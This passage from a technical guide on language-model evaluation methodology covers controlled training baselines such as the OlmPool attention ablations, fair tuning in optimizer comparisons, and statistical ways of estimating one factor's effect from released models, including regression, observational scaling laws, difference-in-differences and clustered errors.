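The rival's 12 per cent is better than this range, which suggests some other advantage, but the range depends on a guessed floor. If the floor were zero, the range would run from about 10 to 20 per cent, and compute alone could explain the result. Evaluators should try several plausible floors and exponents, and credit the rival with a further advantage only if its score lies outside all the resulting ranges. They should also vary the compute ratio, because even with Epoch AI's "confident" estimates, an apparent ratio of 100 could be anything from about 11 to 900.

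The exponents should come from models tested on the same benchmark, since error falls at different rates on different tasks. A public family of models trained at several sizes, such as the open-sci-ref baselines, can supply them. This still assumes that the small model's method would improve at a similar rate, which it might not, since the scaling curves of CLIP and MaMMUT cross.

It is often better to compare models that are closer in compute. If the larger model's developer has also released smaller versions, the evaluator can test the one nearest in compute to the other model, which may reduce a hundredfold gap to a threefold one. This works only if the developer trained the smaller version independently of the larger one. If it was trained on the larger model's answers, its score also reflects the larger model's training compute, which the 6ND estimate for the smaller version leaves out.

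## Training matched models as controlled baselines

If no published models are similar enough to compare, researchers can train matched models with and without the component under study. The model without it is the controlled baseline. This is the most direct way to measure the component's effect, but training is expensive, and runs that appear matched may still differ in ways that affect the result.

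### Building the baseline

A controlled experiment has six steps:

1. Choose one change. If it alters the number of parameters, make up the difference elsewhere in the network.
2. Use the same documents in the same order, the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the same number of tokens and the same shape of learning-rate schedule.
3. Give the parameters that both versions share the same starting values.
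4. Tune each version's settings with equal effort, on data kept apart from the final test.
5. Train each version to the end of its schedule, from several random starts.
6. Test all the finished models under one protocol.

Developers usually prepare a language model's training text by joining documents together and cutting the result into pieces of equal length. Keeping the data order fixed therefore requires using the same tokenizer and piece length, since changing either one changes what the model sees at every step. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) fixed both, along with the random seed, and wrote loading code that gives the same order on any number of processors.

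### Twenty-six models on the same data

OlmPool, a set of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and two universities, applies this design at a realistic size. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models with 7.0 to 8.1 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens each. Every model then went through the same second stage of training, on 10 billion tokens in sequences of about 64,000, to extend the length of text it could handle. All the models shared the same data, data order, tokenizer, batch size and learning-rate schedule.

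The models differed mainly in attention, the part of the network through which each token draws on earlier ones. An attention head compares a token's "query" with the "keys" of earlier tokens and takes information, the "values", mostly from those that match best. Bertsch and colleagues varied four choices, each of which appears in at least one of the Llama, Qwen and Olmo model families:

| Choice | What it does | Why developers use it |
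|---|---|---|
| Sliding-window attention | Three of every four layers use only the latest 4,096 tokens | Saves memory |
| Grouped-query attention | Several heads share the same keys and values | Saves memory |
| QK norm | Rescales queries and keys before comparing them | Makes training more stable |
| Short pretraining pieces | Pieces have 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192 | Speeds up training |

Grouped-query attention removes some parameters, so the researchers widened other layers to compensate.

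The main test was HELMET, which includes ranking documents and answering questions about long texts. With inputs of about 32,000 tokens ("HELMET at 32K"), scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4.

Short tests run before the second stage predicted these differences poorly. The models' average result on 16 short-text benchmarks explained only 17 per cent of the variation in their later HELMET scores (an R² of 0.17), and HELMET's own shortest version explained 32 per cent. One reason is that the models were nearly equal on short text, so chance strongly affected their order. A different random start could shift a score on these early tests by up to 58 per cent of the range between models. Short tests might predict more in a more varied set of models, but they would not have helped a developer choose among these designs.

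### Effects that appear only in combination

Four of the models form a two-by-two design for sliding windows and grouped-query attention. None of them uses QK norm or short pretraining pieces. These are their scores on HELMET at 32K:

| | Separate keys and values | Shared keys and values |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 54.4 | 52.4 |
| Sliding windows | 53.7 | 44.8 |

Sliding windows alone cost 0.7 points and sharing alone costs 2.0. If the two costs simply added up, a model with both would score 51.7, but it scored 44.8. The interaction is

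(44.8 − 52.4) − (53.7 − 54.4) = −6.9

The models with QK norm show the same pattern. Without grouped-query attention, sliding windows lowered the score from 48.7 to 47.5. With it, they lowered the score from 48.5 to 35.2 in one run and to 38.8 in another. Across their comparisons, Bertsch and colleagues report that sliding windows lowered the score by 1.1 points without grouped-query attention and by about 9 with it.

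A developer who tested one change at a time would have accepted both changes as nearly free, and would have discovered the damage only after training a model with both. Grouped-query attention is not the only choice that makes sliding windows costly, either. In a pair of models with separate keys and values but short pretraining pieces, sliding windows lowered the score from 42.9 to 35.0. The number of the four choices that a model used was the best predictor of its HELMET score, with an R² of 0.67. (It was 0.61 when the researchers predicted each model from the other 25.)

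### How much of a difference is chance

OlmPool includes four pairs of models that differ only in their random starting values. Their scores on HELMET at 32K differ by 1.2, 3.6, 3.9 and 4.5 points. The standard deviation of a single run follows from these differences d in k pairs:

s = √(Σd² / 2k) = √((1.2² + 3.6² + 3.9² + 4.5²) / 8) ≈ 2.5

The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the true effect of sliding windows alone, measured as a 1.1-point drop, could easily be zero. The interaction of −6.9 comes from four runs and has a standard error of 5. The models with QK norm give an interaction of about −10.3, and the average of the two estimates is −8.6 with a standard error of 3.4. The interaction is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. On RULER, another long-text test, both sets of models give interactions of about −6.

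Measuring small effects takes many runs. To measure a 2-point effect with a standard error of 1 point, a researcher would need

n = 2s² / 1² = 2 × 2.5² ≈ 13

runs of each version, or 26 models in all, as many as in the whole of OlmPool. Giving both versions the same starting values may reduce this number, if runs that start alike also tend to end alike.

A full factorial design, which trains a model for every combination of the choices, makes better use of the same budget. Four yes-or-no choices have 16 combinations. Each choice is present in eight models and absent from the other eight, so the estimate of its average effect has a standard error of 2.5 × √(1/8 + 1/8), or about 1.25 points. Changing one part at a time would take only five models, but the standard error would be 3.5 points and interactions between choices could not be measured. OlmPool covers 12 of the 16 combinations, some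 of them several times.

### Architecture and data in Llama 3

Developers have found it easier to extend Llama 3 to long texts than some other models. Meta did not disclose Llama 3's pretraining data, so outsiders could not tell whether the architecture or the data was responsible. Bertsch and colleagues trained the architectures of Llama 3, Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 on the same data. The resulting models scored 52.4, 47.5 and 46.9 respectively on HELMET at 32K tokens. The Llama 3 architecture did best without any of Meta's data, so that data cannot explain its lead in this experiment.

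Bertsch and colleagues conclude that Llama 3's strength comes mainly from its architecture. Their experiment is good evidence that the architecture helps, but it can't show how much Meta's data adds. Measuring that would also require training the other architectures on Meta's data, which only Meta could do.

The lead of about 5 points also comes from single runs and is only 1.4 times its standard error, but other models in the pool make chance a less likely explanation. Olmo 3's score rose from 47.5 to 53.7 when its normalisation (QK norm and the position of another rescaling step) was replaced with Llama 3's. The reverse change lowered Llama 3's score from 52.4 to 48.5.

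A longer second stage did not close the gap. Bertsch and colleagues repeated that stage with 1 billion and 50 billion tokens for the Llama 3 architecture, the Olmo 3 architecture and the worst architecture in the pool. The worst architecture scored lower after 50 billion tokens than Llama 3's did after 1 billion. A different method of extending the models also ranked Llama 3's architecture above Olmo 3's.

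### The same seed but different starting values

Researchers often use the same random seed to match starting values, but this can fail without warning. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, describe a case from experiments that their AI research system, Qiushi Engine, ran largely on its own. The system compared compact restatements with exact repetition as training text on two architectures, one complete and one without the attention terms that deal with position. The estimated interaction between architecture and text was −0.69, which suggested that the benefit of restatements depended on those terms.

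A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, which the program draws from as it creates each part of the model. If one architecture has fewer parts, or the program creates them in a different order, the parts created later get different numbers from the same seed. In this experiment, 53 of the 140 tensors (blocks of parameters) that the architectures shared had different starting values. When the system copied the starting values between the architectures, the interaction moved to +0.07, with an interval that included zero. The architecture without the position terms still did worse overall.

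Before training, researchers should compare the names, shapes and values of all shared tensors, and copy the values from one model to the other wherever they differ. They should still repeat the comparison from several random starts, because a result from one set of starting values may not hold for another.

Other differences can go unnoticed. OlmPool's training software skips any update with an abnormally large gradient (the signal used to adjust the model's parameters), so the models did not all learn from exactly the same text. Bertsch and colleagues report that such skips were very rare.

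The order of the training data can affect which learning rate is best. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) re-examined Sophia, an optimiser whose developers had carefully tuned the baseline's learning rate. The software the developers used had not fully shuffled the training text, which made the baseline's best learning rate much lower than with proper shuffling. With fully shuffled text, Sophia gave no significant speedup on models below 0.5 billion parameters.

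### Equal tuning effort

Vision research ran into the problem of unequal tuning years ago. Researchers compared new architectures trained with modern methods against a ResNet-50 accuracy of 76.5 per cent, which had been obtained with much older methods. When Bello and colleagues retrained ResNets with modern methods and better scaling rules, the ResNets were 1.7 to 2.7 times faster than the newer EfficientNets at similar accuracy. To check whether the EfficientNets had been at a disadvantage, the team also retrained several of them with one of the newer methods and found no improvement.

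Optimisers for language models have a similar history. AdamW has long been the standard, and many papers have claimed that a new optimiser reaches the same loss 1.4 to 2 times faster. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that several of these papers used an AdamW baseline with settings from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as most of the claimed gains.

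They then compared eleven optimisers, including AdamW, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The tuning had three phases:

1. For each optimiser, they varied one setting at a time and kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until nothing helped, for six combinations of model size and amount of data.
2. They identified the settings whose best values changed with scale, and tuned only those for six more combinations.
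3. They fitted a formula for how the best values change with scale, and used it to choose settings for the largest models.

To check the formula, they ran a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. The predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

They measured speedup in the same way as the compute-equivalent gain, but using training data instead of compute. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. Among the best was Muon, which treats each block of weights as a matrix instead of adjusting every number separately. The best optimisers were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, after 193 billion tokens, Muon averaged 67.0 per cent on ten benchmarks and AdamW averaged 67.2.

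Using the same settings for every optimiser would also have been unfair. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for the optimiser Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. For Soap, another of the faster optimisers, doubling the best learning rate eliminated its lead over a slower one. The researchers also advise comparing only finished runs, because the optimisers' ranking can change as the learning rate falls towards the end of training.

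Fixed settings can also explain why careful studies disagree. A benchmark by Semenov and colleagues from about the same time ranked Mars and AdEMAMix above Muon. Wen, Hall and colleagues suspect that batch size was the main reason. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned runs used at most about 100,000 tokens per update, while Wen and Hall's runs used at least 400,000. If this explanation is right, each ranking could be correct for the batch sizes used to produce it.

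OlmPool used Olmo 3's training settings for all 26 models because tuning each one separately would have taken too much compute. Bertsch and colleagues argue that this was reasonable because the models had similar sizes and nearly all had the same depth, so their best learning rates should have been similar. The settings probably favoured Olmo 3's design if they favoured any, yet Llama 3's design did better.

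### What counts as equal effort

Giving each method the same number of trials doesn't guarantee equal tuning. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tried 23 combinations of settings each for Muon and AdamW on four small tasks, two in language and two in vision. They then trained each optimizer's best combination from five matched random starts. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs.

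To see how the result depended on tuning, they calculated how far an evaluator would fall short of the best of the 23 after trying only some of them:

| Combinations tried | AdamW's average shortfall | Muon's average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

On the language tasks, Muon's validation loss, averaged over all of training, was only 3 to 4 per cent lower than AdamW's. With a single random combination of each, Muon's extra shortfall is about 6 points, which is larger than its lead, so an evaluator would probably see AdamW win on language. After five combinations, the extra shortfall falls to 1.3 points, too small to put AdamW ahead. These figures depend on which combinations were in the two pools.

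Which optimizer did better on language also depended on what the researchers held equal. With equal training time on one A100 processor, AdamW did better on both language tasks, by 3 to 7 per cent, and Muon did better on both vision tasks, by about 20 per cent. Muon's own calculations took up 56 to 70 per cent of its training time, but Akhtar and colleagues used very small models and a basic version of the software, and better software would help Muon.

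Earlier tuning by other people can also make a comparison unfair. Modded-NanoGPT is a public contest to train a small language model to a target loss as quickly as possible. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) points out that participants had tuned the later record-holding setups heavily around the Muon optimiser. A new optimiser tested in one of these setups with only a few settings retuned is at a disadvantage, even though both methods run in the same environment. The paper therefore treats an early record, set soon after Muon was introduced, as the most direct comparison.

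Researchers should report how many tuning trials each method had, the range searched for each setting and the best result after each number of trials. If a method does best at the edge of a range, they should widen that range. They should give the older method the same search as the new one, starting from the older method's best published settings.

### Baselines that others can train against

Most research groups cannot afford to train both models in every comparison. If one group trains a baseline and shares it, the others need to train only their own models, provided that they follow the same procedure.

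Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025) released a grid of such models in *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01*, with 0.13, 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters. They trained them on eight datasets (C4, the Pile, SlimPajama, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-baseline, Nemotron-CC-HQ, the English part of HPLT-2.0, and CommonCorpus), using 50 billion, 300 billion and, for the three best datasets, 1 trillion tokens. All the intermediate checkpoints, logs and training code are public. A team with a new architecture can pick a model size, dataset and token count from the grid, train its own model to match, and run the same 11 tests.

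A weak baseline would make any new method look good, so the baseline was checked against Hugging Face's 1.7-billion-parameter models. Trained on FineWeb-Edu, the baseline averaged 54.9 per cent after 300 billion tokens, while Hugging Face's model averaged 54.1 after 350 billion. On C4, the baseline averaged 54.8 and Hugging Face's model 50.6. The baseline's settings were tuned at 1.3 billion parameters and reused at every size, so the smallest models may be less well tuned. A badly trained small model would steepen a trend line drawn across sizes, making the method seem to improve faster with scale.

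Matching the training procedure doesn't remove the effect of training on the test task. After 1 trillion tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ averaged about 66 per cent on the 11 tests, and the one trained on DCLM-baseline about 57. Nemotron-CC-HQ contains many generated texts that resemble instructions and questions. On two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the Nemotron model scored 50 and 62 per cent, while the DCLM model was at about the level of random guessing. Without these two tests, the averages are 67.9 and 65.2, and Nemotron's lead shrinks from about 8 points to less than 3. A developer who wants a model that can answer multiple-choice questions still has good reason to use Nemotron-CC-HQ.

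Magnusson and colleagues provide a different kind of baseline with Paloma. They trained six models with 1 billion parameters on about 150 billion tokens each, from Dolma, the Pile, RedPajama, Falcon RefinedWeb, C4 and the English part of mC4. They then measured how well each model predicted text from 546 domains, such as individual Reddit forums and programming languages. They offer five guidelines for such comparisons:

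1. Remove test material from the training data. Paloma drops a whole training document if any paragraph of at least 13 tokens also appears in the test.
2. Keep the training order fixed.
3. Take test samples large enough to measure every domain about equally well.
4. Use the same vocabulary of tokens for all models, or failing that, measure error per byte of text.
5. Feed the test text to every model in the same way.

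With these controls, researchers can find out which training corpus produces the best model, which model does best at equal compute, which model needs the least compute to reach a given result, and how results improve with scale. Magnusson and colleagues ask anyone who doesn't follow a guideline to report this as a limitation.

A single overall score can mislead. In one of their results, the same model had a perplexity of 14 on academic papers from Dolma and 391,171 on papers from RedPajama. Differences in document processing between the two collections can produce such a gap, even when the papers are similar. The models trained only on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, also improved less consistently across domains during training.

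### The cost of control

Training OlmPool took about 170,000 hours on H100 processors, or about 6,500 per model. At an assumed $2 an hour, the pool would cost $340,000, not counting early experiments and testing. Many academic groups could not afford this, but it is a small sum for a leading developer. By the 6ND formula, the 26 models together took about 1/36 of the compute needed to train one 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens.

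The main objection to controlled experiments is that their results may not hold at the scale where developers would apply them. These experiments are affordable mainly because they are small. Each OlmPool model took about 900 times less compute than that single large model.

Some findings have held over the range that researchers could test. Bertsch and colleagues took an architecture similar to Olmo 3's and the worst architecture in their pool, and extended the pretraining of both from 70 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The Olmo-like architecture stayed ahead throughout. In open-sci-ref, the best datasets kept their ranking from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the gaps between datasets grew with model size.

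The optimisers are the clearest warning that results can change with model size, because their advantage shrank as models grew. Wen, Hall and colleagues predicted from 16 training runs that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Results can also change with the amount of data. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) trained models with 30 to 600 million parameters on 5 to 2,560 tokens per parameter, and found that the ranking of the two optimisers after fine-tuning reversed with more pretraining data.

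But researchers can sometimes fix the cause of a shrinking gain. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the cause was weight decay, which affects how quickly the weights change direction. They replaced it with Hyperball, a rule that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball had a speedup of 20 to 30 per cent over AdamW, compared with about 10 per cent for ordinary Muon. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. The 8-billion result is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand. It also doesn't refute the prediction for 7 billion parameters, which was about ordinary Muon.

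Developers of much larger models have adopted Muon anyway. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 used it for pretraining, and Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss. This suggests the small experiments correctly identified Muon as promising. It is weak evidence of how large the speedup is at that scale, because developers may also value stability, and adopting an optimiser doesn't test it against a tuned AdamW.

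Small experiments are therefore more reliable for choosing what to try at large scale than for predicting how much it will help. Researchers should run the comparison at three or more sizes and see how the gap changes. If it stays the same or grows, training one matched pair at the largest size their compute allows is a sensible final check. If it shrinks steadily, they should not claim an advantage beyond the sizes they tested.

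## Estimating one factor's effect from models that already exist

Evaluators who can't train matched models can use the thousands of models already available. They can directly compare models that happen to differ in only a few respects, or gather many models and separate the effects of their differences statistically.

### Natural pairs

| Pair | Evidence about | Usually the same | Often different |
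|---|---|---|---|
| Two sizes of one model family | Scale | Architecture, tokenizer, most of the corpus | Number of tokens, learning rate, training on a larger model's answers |
| A base model and its fine-tuned version | Fine-tuning as a whole | Everything up to the end of pretraining | Every part of the fine-tuning, and the prompt format that suits each model |
| Two fine-tuned versions of one base | Fine-tuning methods | Backbone, with its corpus and scale | Fine-tuning data and tuning effort |

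Even a close pair can leave a lot unexplained. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, give these accuracies on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark:

| Base model | Base | After about 500 instruction examples | Released instruction-tuned versions (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 5% | 11% |
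| Gemma-2-9B | 13% | 12% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23% | 28% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29% | 32% | 55% |

The released versions of Qwen2.5-14B score 26 points higher than their base model, so fine-tuning clearly helped. But their developers may also have used mathematics problems, reinforcement learning and much else. Jin and colleagues produced the scores in the middle column by fine-tuning each base model on examples from IFEval, a test of how exactly a model follows instructions. This small amount of fine-tuning added only 3 points to Qwen2.5-14B's score and nothing to the scores of Llama or Gemma.

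### Regression across 92 models

In a regression, researchers record the features of many models and fit a formula that predicts each model's score from its features. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) did this for 92 open base models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. The architectural features included the number of layers, the type of attention and the positional embedding (how the network represents word order). The data features included the number of tokens and the shares of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic texts.

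Many developers had not disclosed these shares. Liu and colleagues therefore had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt, sorted the texts by type and used the results as extra features. The estimated share of web text correlated closely (0.92) with the real share where that was known. The method can show roughly what kinds of text a model learned from, but it shows much less about the quality of those texts.

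To predict scores, the researchers used a large set of small decision trees, each of which sorts models by their features. They fitted the trees on two thirds of the models and tested them on the remaining third, in rotation. They started with only parameters and tokens, then kept adding whichever feature lowered the error most. These are the average errors in points:

| Benchmark | Guessing the median score | Parameters and tokens | With added features |
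|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (completing a passage) | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 |
| HumanEval | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 |
| GSM8K | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 |
| MMLU (five examples in the prompt) | 12.25 | 3.97 | 3.54 |

Scale accounts for most of the differences in the models' benchmark performance. The added features lowered the remaining error by 3 to 28 per cent, depending on the benchmark. Some improvement was to be expected, since the features were chosen for lowering the error on these same 92 models.

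The share of code was the most informative addition. Models with more than about 20 to 25 per cent code did better on HumanEval and worse on language tests, and Liu and colleagues suggest 15 to 25 per cent as a compromise. Architectural choices unrelated to size had minor effects. To check the findings about data, they trained models of 460 million parameters on different mixtures. The results largely agreed, but the runs stopped after a tenth of their learning-rate schedule.

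### When good choices travel together

Regression can give a badly wrong answer if developers who make one good choice also tend to make others. Suppose that developer P trains on carefully selected data, which adds 8 points to a model's score, and developer Q uses ordinary data. A new architecture adds 1 point. Each developer releases five models, all with the same training compute:

| | New architecture | Old architecture |
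|---|---|---|
| Developer P (selected data) | 4 models, each scoring 59 | 1 model, scoring 58 |
| Developer Q (ordinary data) | 1 model, scoring 51 | 4 models, each scoring 50 |

The five models with the new architecture average 57.4 and the other five average 51.6. An analyst who knows the architecture and compute, but not the data, would conclude that the architecture adds 5.8 points. The error equals the effect of the data times the difference in how often it accompanies each architecture:

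apparent effect = 1 + 8 × (4/5 − 1/5) = 5.8

Comparing models within each developer gives the right answer, a 1-point effect in both cases (59 − 58 and 51 − 50). But this relies on the two models that break the pattern, P's model with the old architecture and Q's model with the new one. If P had used only the new architecture and Q only the old one, the gap would be 9 points and no regression could divide it between architecture and data.

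Something similar may have happened with rotary embeddings, a popular way of representing word order. In the abstract of an earlier draft, Liu and colleagues said that rotary embeddings performed better than learned ones, but they left this claim out of the later abstract. In the later version, they estimate the advantage at about 1.5 points, after adjusting for parameters, tokens and the tendency of noisy results to look large. This estimate may still include the effect of better data, which this calculation did not adjust for.

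The usual remedy is to give each developer its own term in the regression. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted this formula to 809 models:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here y is the MMLU-Pro score as a fraction and C is training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the left side by 0.79. Microsoft's models did as well as small developers' models would be expected to with 60.5 times as much compute. This advantage adds 0.79 × log₁₀(60.5) ≈ 1.41 to the left side, enough to raise a score of 30 per cent to about 64 per cent.

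The developer effect covers everything that a company's models have in common, such as data, engineering skill and possibly training on the test task. For example, Microsoft trained its Phi models on synthetic text, and Liu and colleagues found that these models generate unusually many question words, which suggests that their training data included question-and-answer material. The developer effect does not capture differences between models from the same company. Among models from major developers, after allowing for developer, period and compute, the model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency was still 41 times more efficient than the one at the 10th.

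### Observational scaling laws

The scaling curves described earlier require many training runs of one procedure. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, built curves from 77 released base models in 21 families instead. They assumed that families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into general abilities, but that the same abilities lead to the same performance on harder tasks in every family:

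S = θ_f log C + ν_f

ln(E / (1 − E)) = β·S + α

S is a short list of ability scores, and E is the error rate on the harder task. θ_f and ν_f are specific to family f, while β and α are the same for all families.

To obtain S, they collected each model's scores on standard benchmarks and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture the most variation. The first combination, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97 per cent. A safety score that closely follows the first combination may mostly measure capability. The second equation doesn't need a model's compute, so it also works for models such as GPT-4 whose developers have not disclosed it.

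Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, then predicted the results of 30 trained with more. The predictions were more accurate than those from compute alone. They also published their formulas before testing them on 20 newer models, including Llama-3.1-405B, and the predictions held up well. These results are strong evidence that the method can forecast scores.

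The method also gives compute-equivalent gains across families. Suppose the right side of the second equation, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, equals 0.8 log₁₀ C − 18 for Llama 2 models. A model from another family reaches 0.4. A Llama 2 model would need log₁₀ C = (0.4 + 18) / 0.8 = 23, or 10²³ operations, to match it. If the other model used 2 × 10²² operations, it was five times as efficient on this task. The calculation doesn't show whether the architecture, data or training recipe caused the difference, because θ_f and ν_f combine the effects of all three.

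The effect of a prompting method is easier to isolate, since evaluators can test every model with and without it. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to models' GSM8K scores with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning, and another to their scores without it. The gap between the curves shows how much the method helps at each level of ability. Fitting the curves to 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same result as using all 47.

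### The base model as a common confounder

Public leaderboards contain thousands of fine-tuned models, many of them built on the same few base models. A strong base model raises the scores of models fine-tuned from it on several tests, so across a whole leaderboard, models that reason well will tend to be good at mathematics, even if improving one ability through fine-tuning does nothing for the other. Jin and colleagues call the base model a common confounder and analyse the models built on each base separately.

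They started with 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had scores on six benchmarks, and identified the base model of 3,360 of them. They then compared how the benchmark scores vary together among the descendants of eight bases. The patterns were nearly the same for two Llama 3 models and three Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but clearly different for Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. When they hid some scores of Qwen2.5-14B's descendants and estimated them from the remaining data, using only those descendants gave better estimates than using the whole leaderboard.

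Jin and colleagues also tried to work out which abilities cause others. For four of the bases, the scores fitted well to a causal chain in which general reasoning contributes to instruction following, which in turn contributes to mathematics. If the last link is right, training in instruction following should improve mathematics. In their fine-tuning experiment it did on the two Qwen models, but not on Llama-3-8B, which is also one of the four bases. When they added two smaller bases, the link to mathematics remained, but the first ability became a trade-off between reasoning and instruction following. The causal chain is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which fits a different model of abilities to data from the same leaderboard, warns against causal readings because its model is purely observational.

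To estimate what a fine-tuning method adds, an analyst should compare models with and without it separately for each base model. This removes the effect of the base model but not of other choices, since people who adopt a new method may also have better fine-tuning data.

### Difference-in-differences

Two models may differ in several ways, but an analyst may have a second test on which the factor under study should make no difference. The gap on that test gives an estimate of what the other differences contribute:

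effect = (A − B on the first test) − (A − B on the second test)

The excess drop on freshly written questions was calculated with this method. *RECIPE-MATCHING, NOT EQUIVALENCE* (Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2026) applies it to MathNet-Retrieve, a benchmark in which a model searches 117,088 documents for a restatement of a mathematics problem written by a language model. The goal was to estimate how much a model gains from training on examples made the same way as the benchmark.

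They trained two versions of one small search model on 6,145 examples each. For version A, a language model wrote the examples using the benchmark's published prompt. For version B, a computer-algebra program made and checked them. The second test used real duplicates, which are olympiad problems that several countries had printed in different languages. These are the percentages of searches in which the correct document came first:

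| | Benchmark (easy level) | Real duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 62.38 | 66.26 |
| Version B | 17.05 | 56.52 |
| Difference | 45.33 | 9.74 |

The estimate is 45.33 − 9.74 = 35.59 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 29.5 to 41.5. Most of version A's lead on the benchmark did not carry over to real problems.

The researchers then dealt with a flaw in the training data. About a third of the examples for both versions started from one of the benchmark's own questions, because a stray heading had hidden the match from their filter. They corrected the filter and retrained both versions in three ways:

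| Training data | Lead on benchmark | Lead on real duplicates | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.33 | 9.74 | 35.59 |
| Filtered, leaving 4,101 examples | 43.11 | 11.04 | 32.07 |
| Restored to 6,145, with new examples for A from new problems | 44.45 | 17.40 | 27.05 |
| Restored to 6,145, with new examples for A from the same problems | 44.38 | 18.73 | 25.65 |

The lead on the benchmark hardly moved, so contamination doesn't explain it. The estimate fell because the lead on real duplicates nearly doubled. Habibullah and colleagues first suspected the new source problems, but using the same problems gave a similar result. They then attributed the change to restoring the number of examples. That could explain why the last two rows differ from the filtered one, but not why they differ from the original, which also had 6,145 examples. Different random starts probably don't explain the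 change either, since the interval that accounts only for them is 32.6 to 38.3. The effect is clearly large, but its size is uncertain by about 10 points, even though the researchers trained both models themselves. Estimates from released models will usually be even less certain.

The result also depends on the choice of second test. With problems reprinted in the same language, version A trailed version B by 5.00 points, which raises the estimate to 50.33. And the method assumes that a point means the same on both tests, although a rise from 17 to 62 per cent may not be comparable with one from 57 to 66. On real duplicates, 78.5 per cent of the benchmark lead was missing when measured in points, but 60.0 per cent when measured by the share of remaining errors that A avoids. Analysts should therefore try more than one second test and more than one scale.

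### Models from one family are not independent

Ordinary standard errors treat every model as a separate piece of evidence, but if one model does better than a regression predicts, the rest of its family probably will too. Clustered standard errors allow for this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for an average score over related questions, which applies equally to an average over related models:

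clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here n is the number of models, s̄ is their average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different models i and j in the same family. When models in the same family tend to score on the same side of the average, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

In a regression, the correction also depends on whether the feature varies within families. The textbook approach that *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) reviews uses two correlations within a cluster, ρ_ε for the errors and ρ_W for the feature. With m models in each family, the variance of the estimated effect is multiplied by about

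1 + (m − 1) × ρ_ε × ρ_W

For example, 90 models might form 18 families of five, with ρ_ε = 0.6. If all members of a family use the same positional embedding, ρ_W is 1 and the factor is 3.4, so the standard error is 1.8 times as large. The 90 models then provide about as much evidence on positional embeddings as 26 independent ones. For a feature that varies as much within families as between them, ρ_W is near 0 and the standard error barely changes. Clustering therefore matters most for architectural choices, which whole families tend to share.

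The correction can change which effects are significant. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, a 2026 software-engineering paper, clustering by project made the confidence intervals 2.4 to 19 times as wide, and only six of fifteen effects remained significant.

Liu and colleagues report p-values as small as 3 × 10⁻²² for the improvement from their added features. These come from 50 random seeds applied to the same 92 models, so they are evidence that the improvement doesn't depend on chance in the fitting, but not that it would extend to new model families. A better test of that would be to leave out one family at a time and predict its scores.

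### Models that nobody released

Developers decide which models to release partly based on their scores. Suppose two equally good architectures both produce models with an average score of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. Developers release every model with the familiar architecture, but release one with the new architecture only if it scores above 50. The released models with the new architecture will average about 54, a 4-point lead that comes entirely from selection.

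Selection can distort estimates of the effect of scale in the same way. If developers release small models only when they are unusually good for their size, small models in general will look more efficient than they are. Mertens and colleagues found weak signs that developers of smaller models use compute more efficiently, and selection could be one reason.

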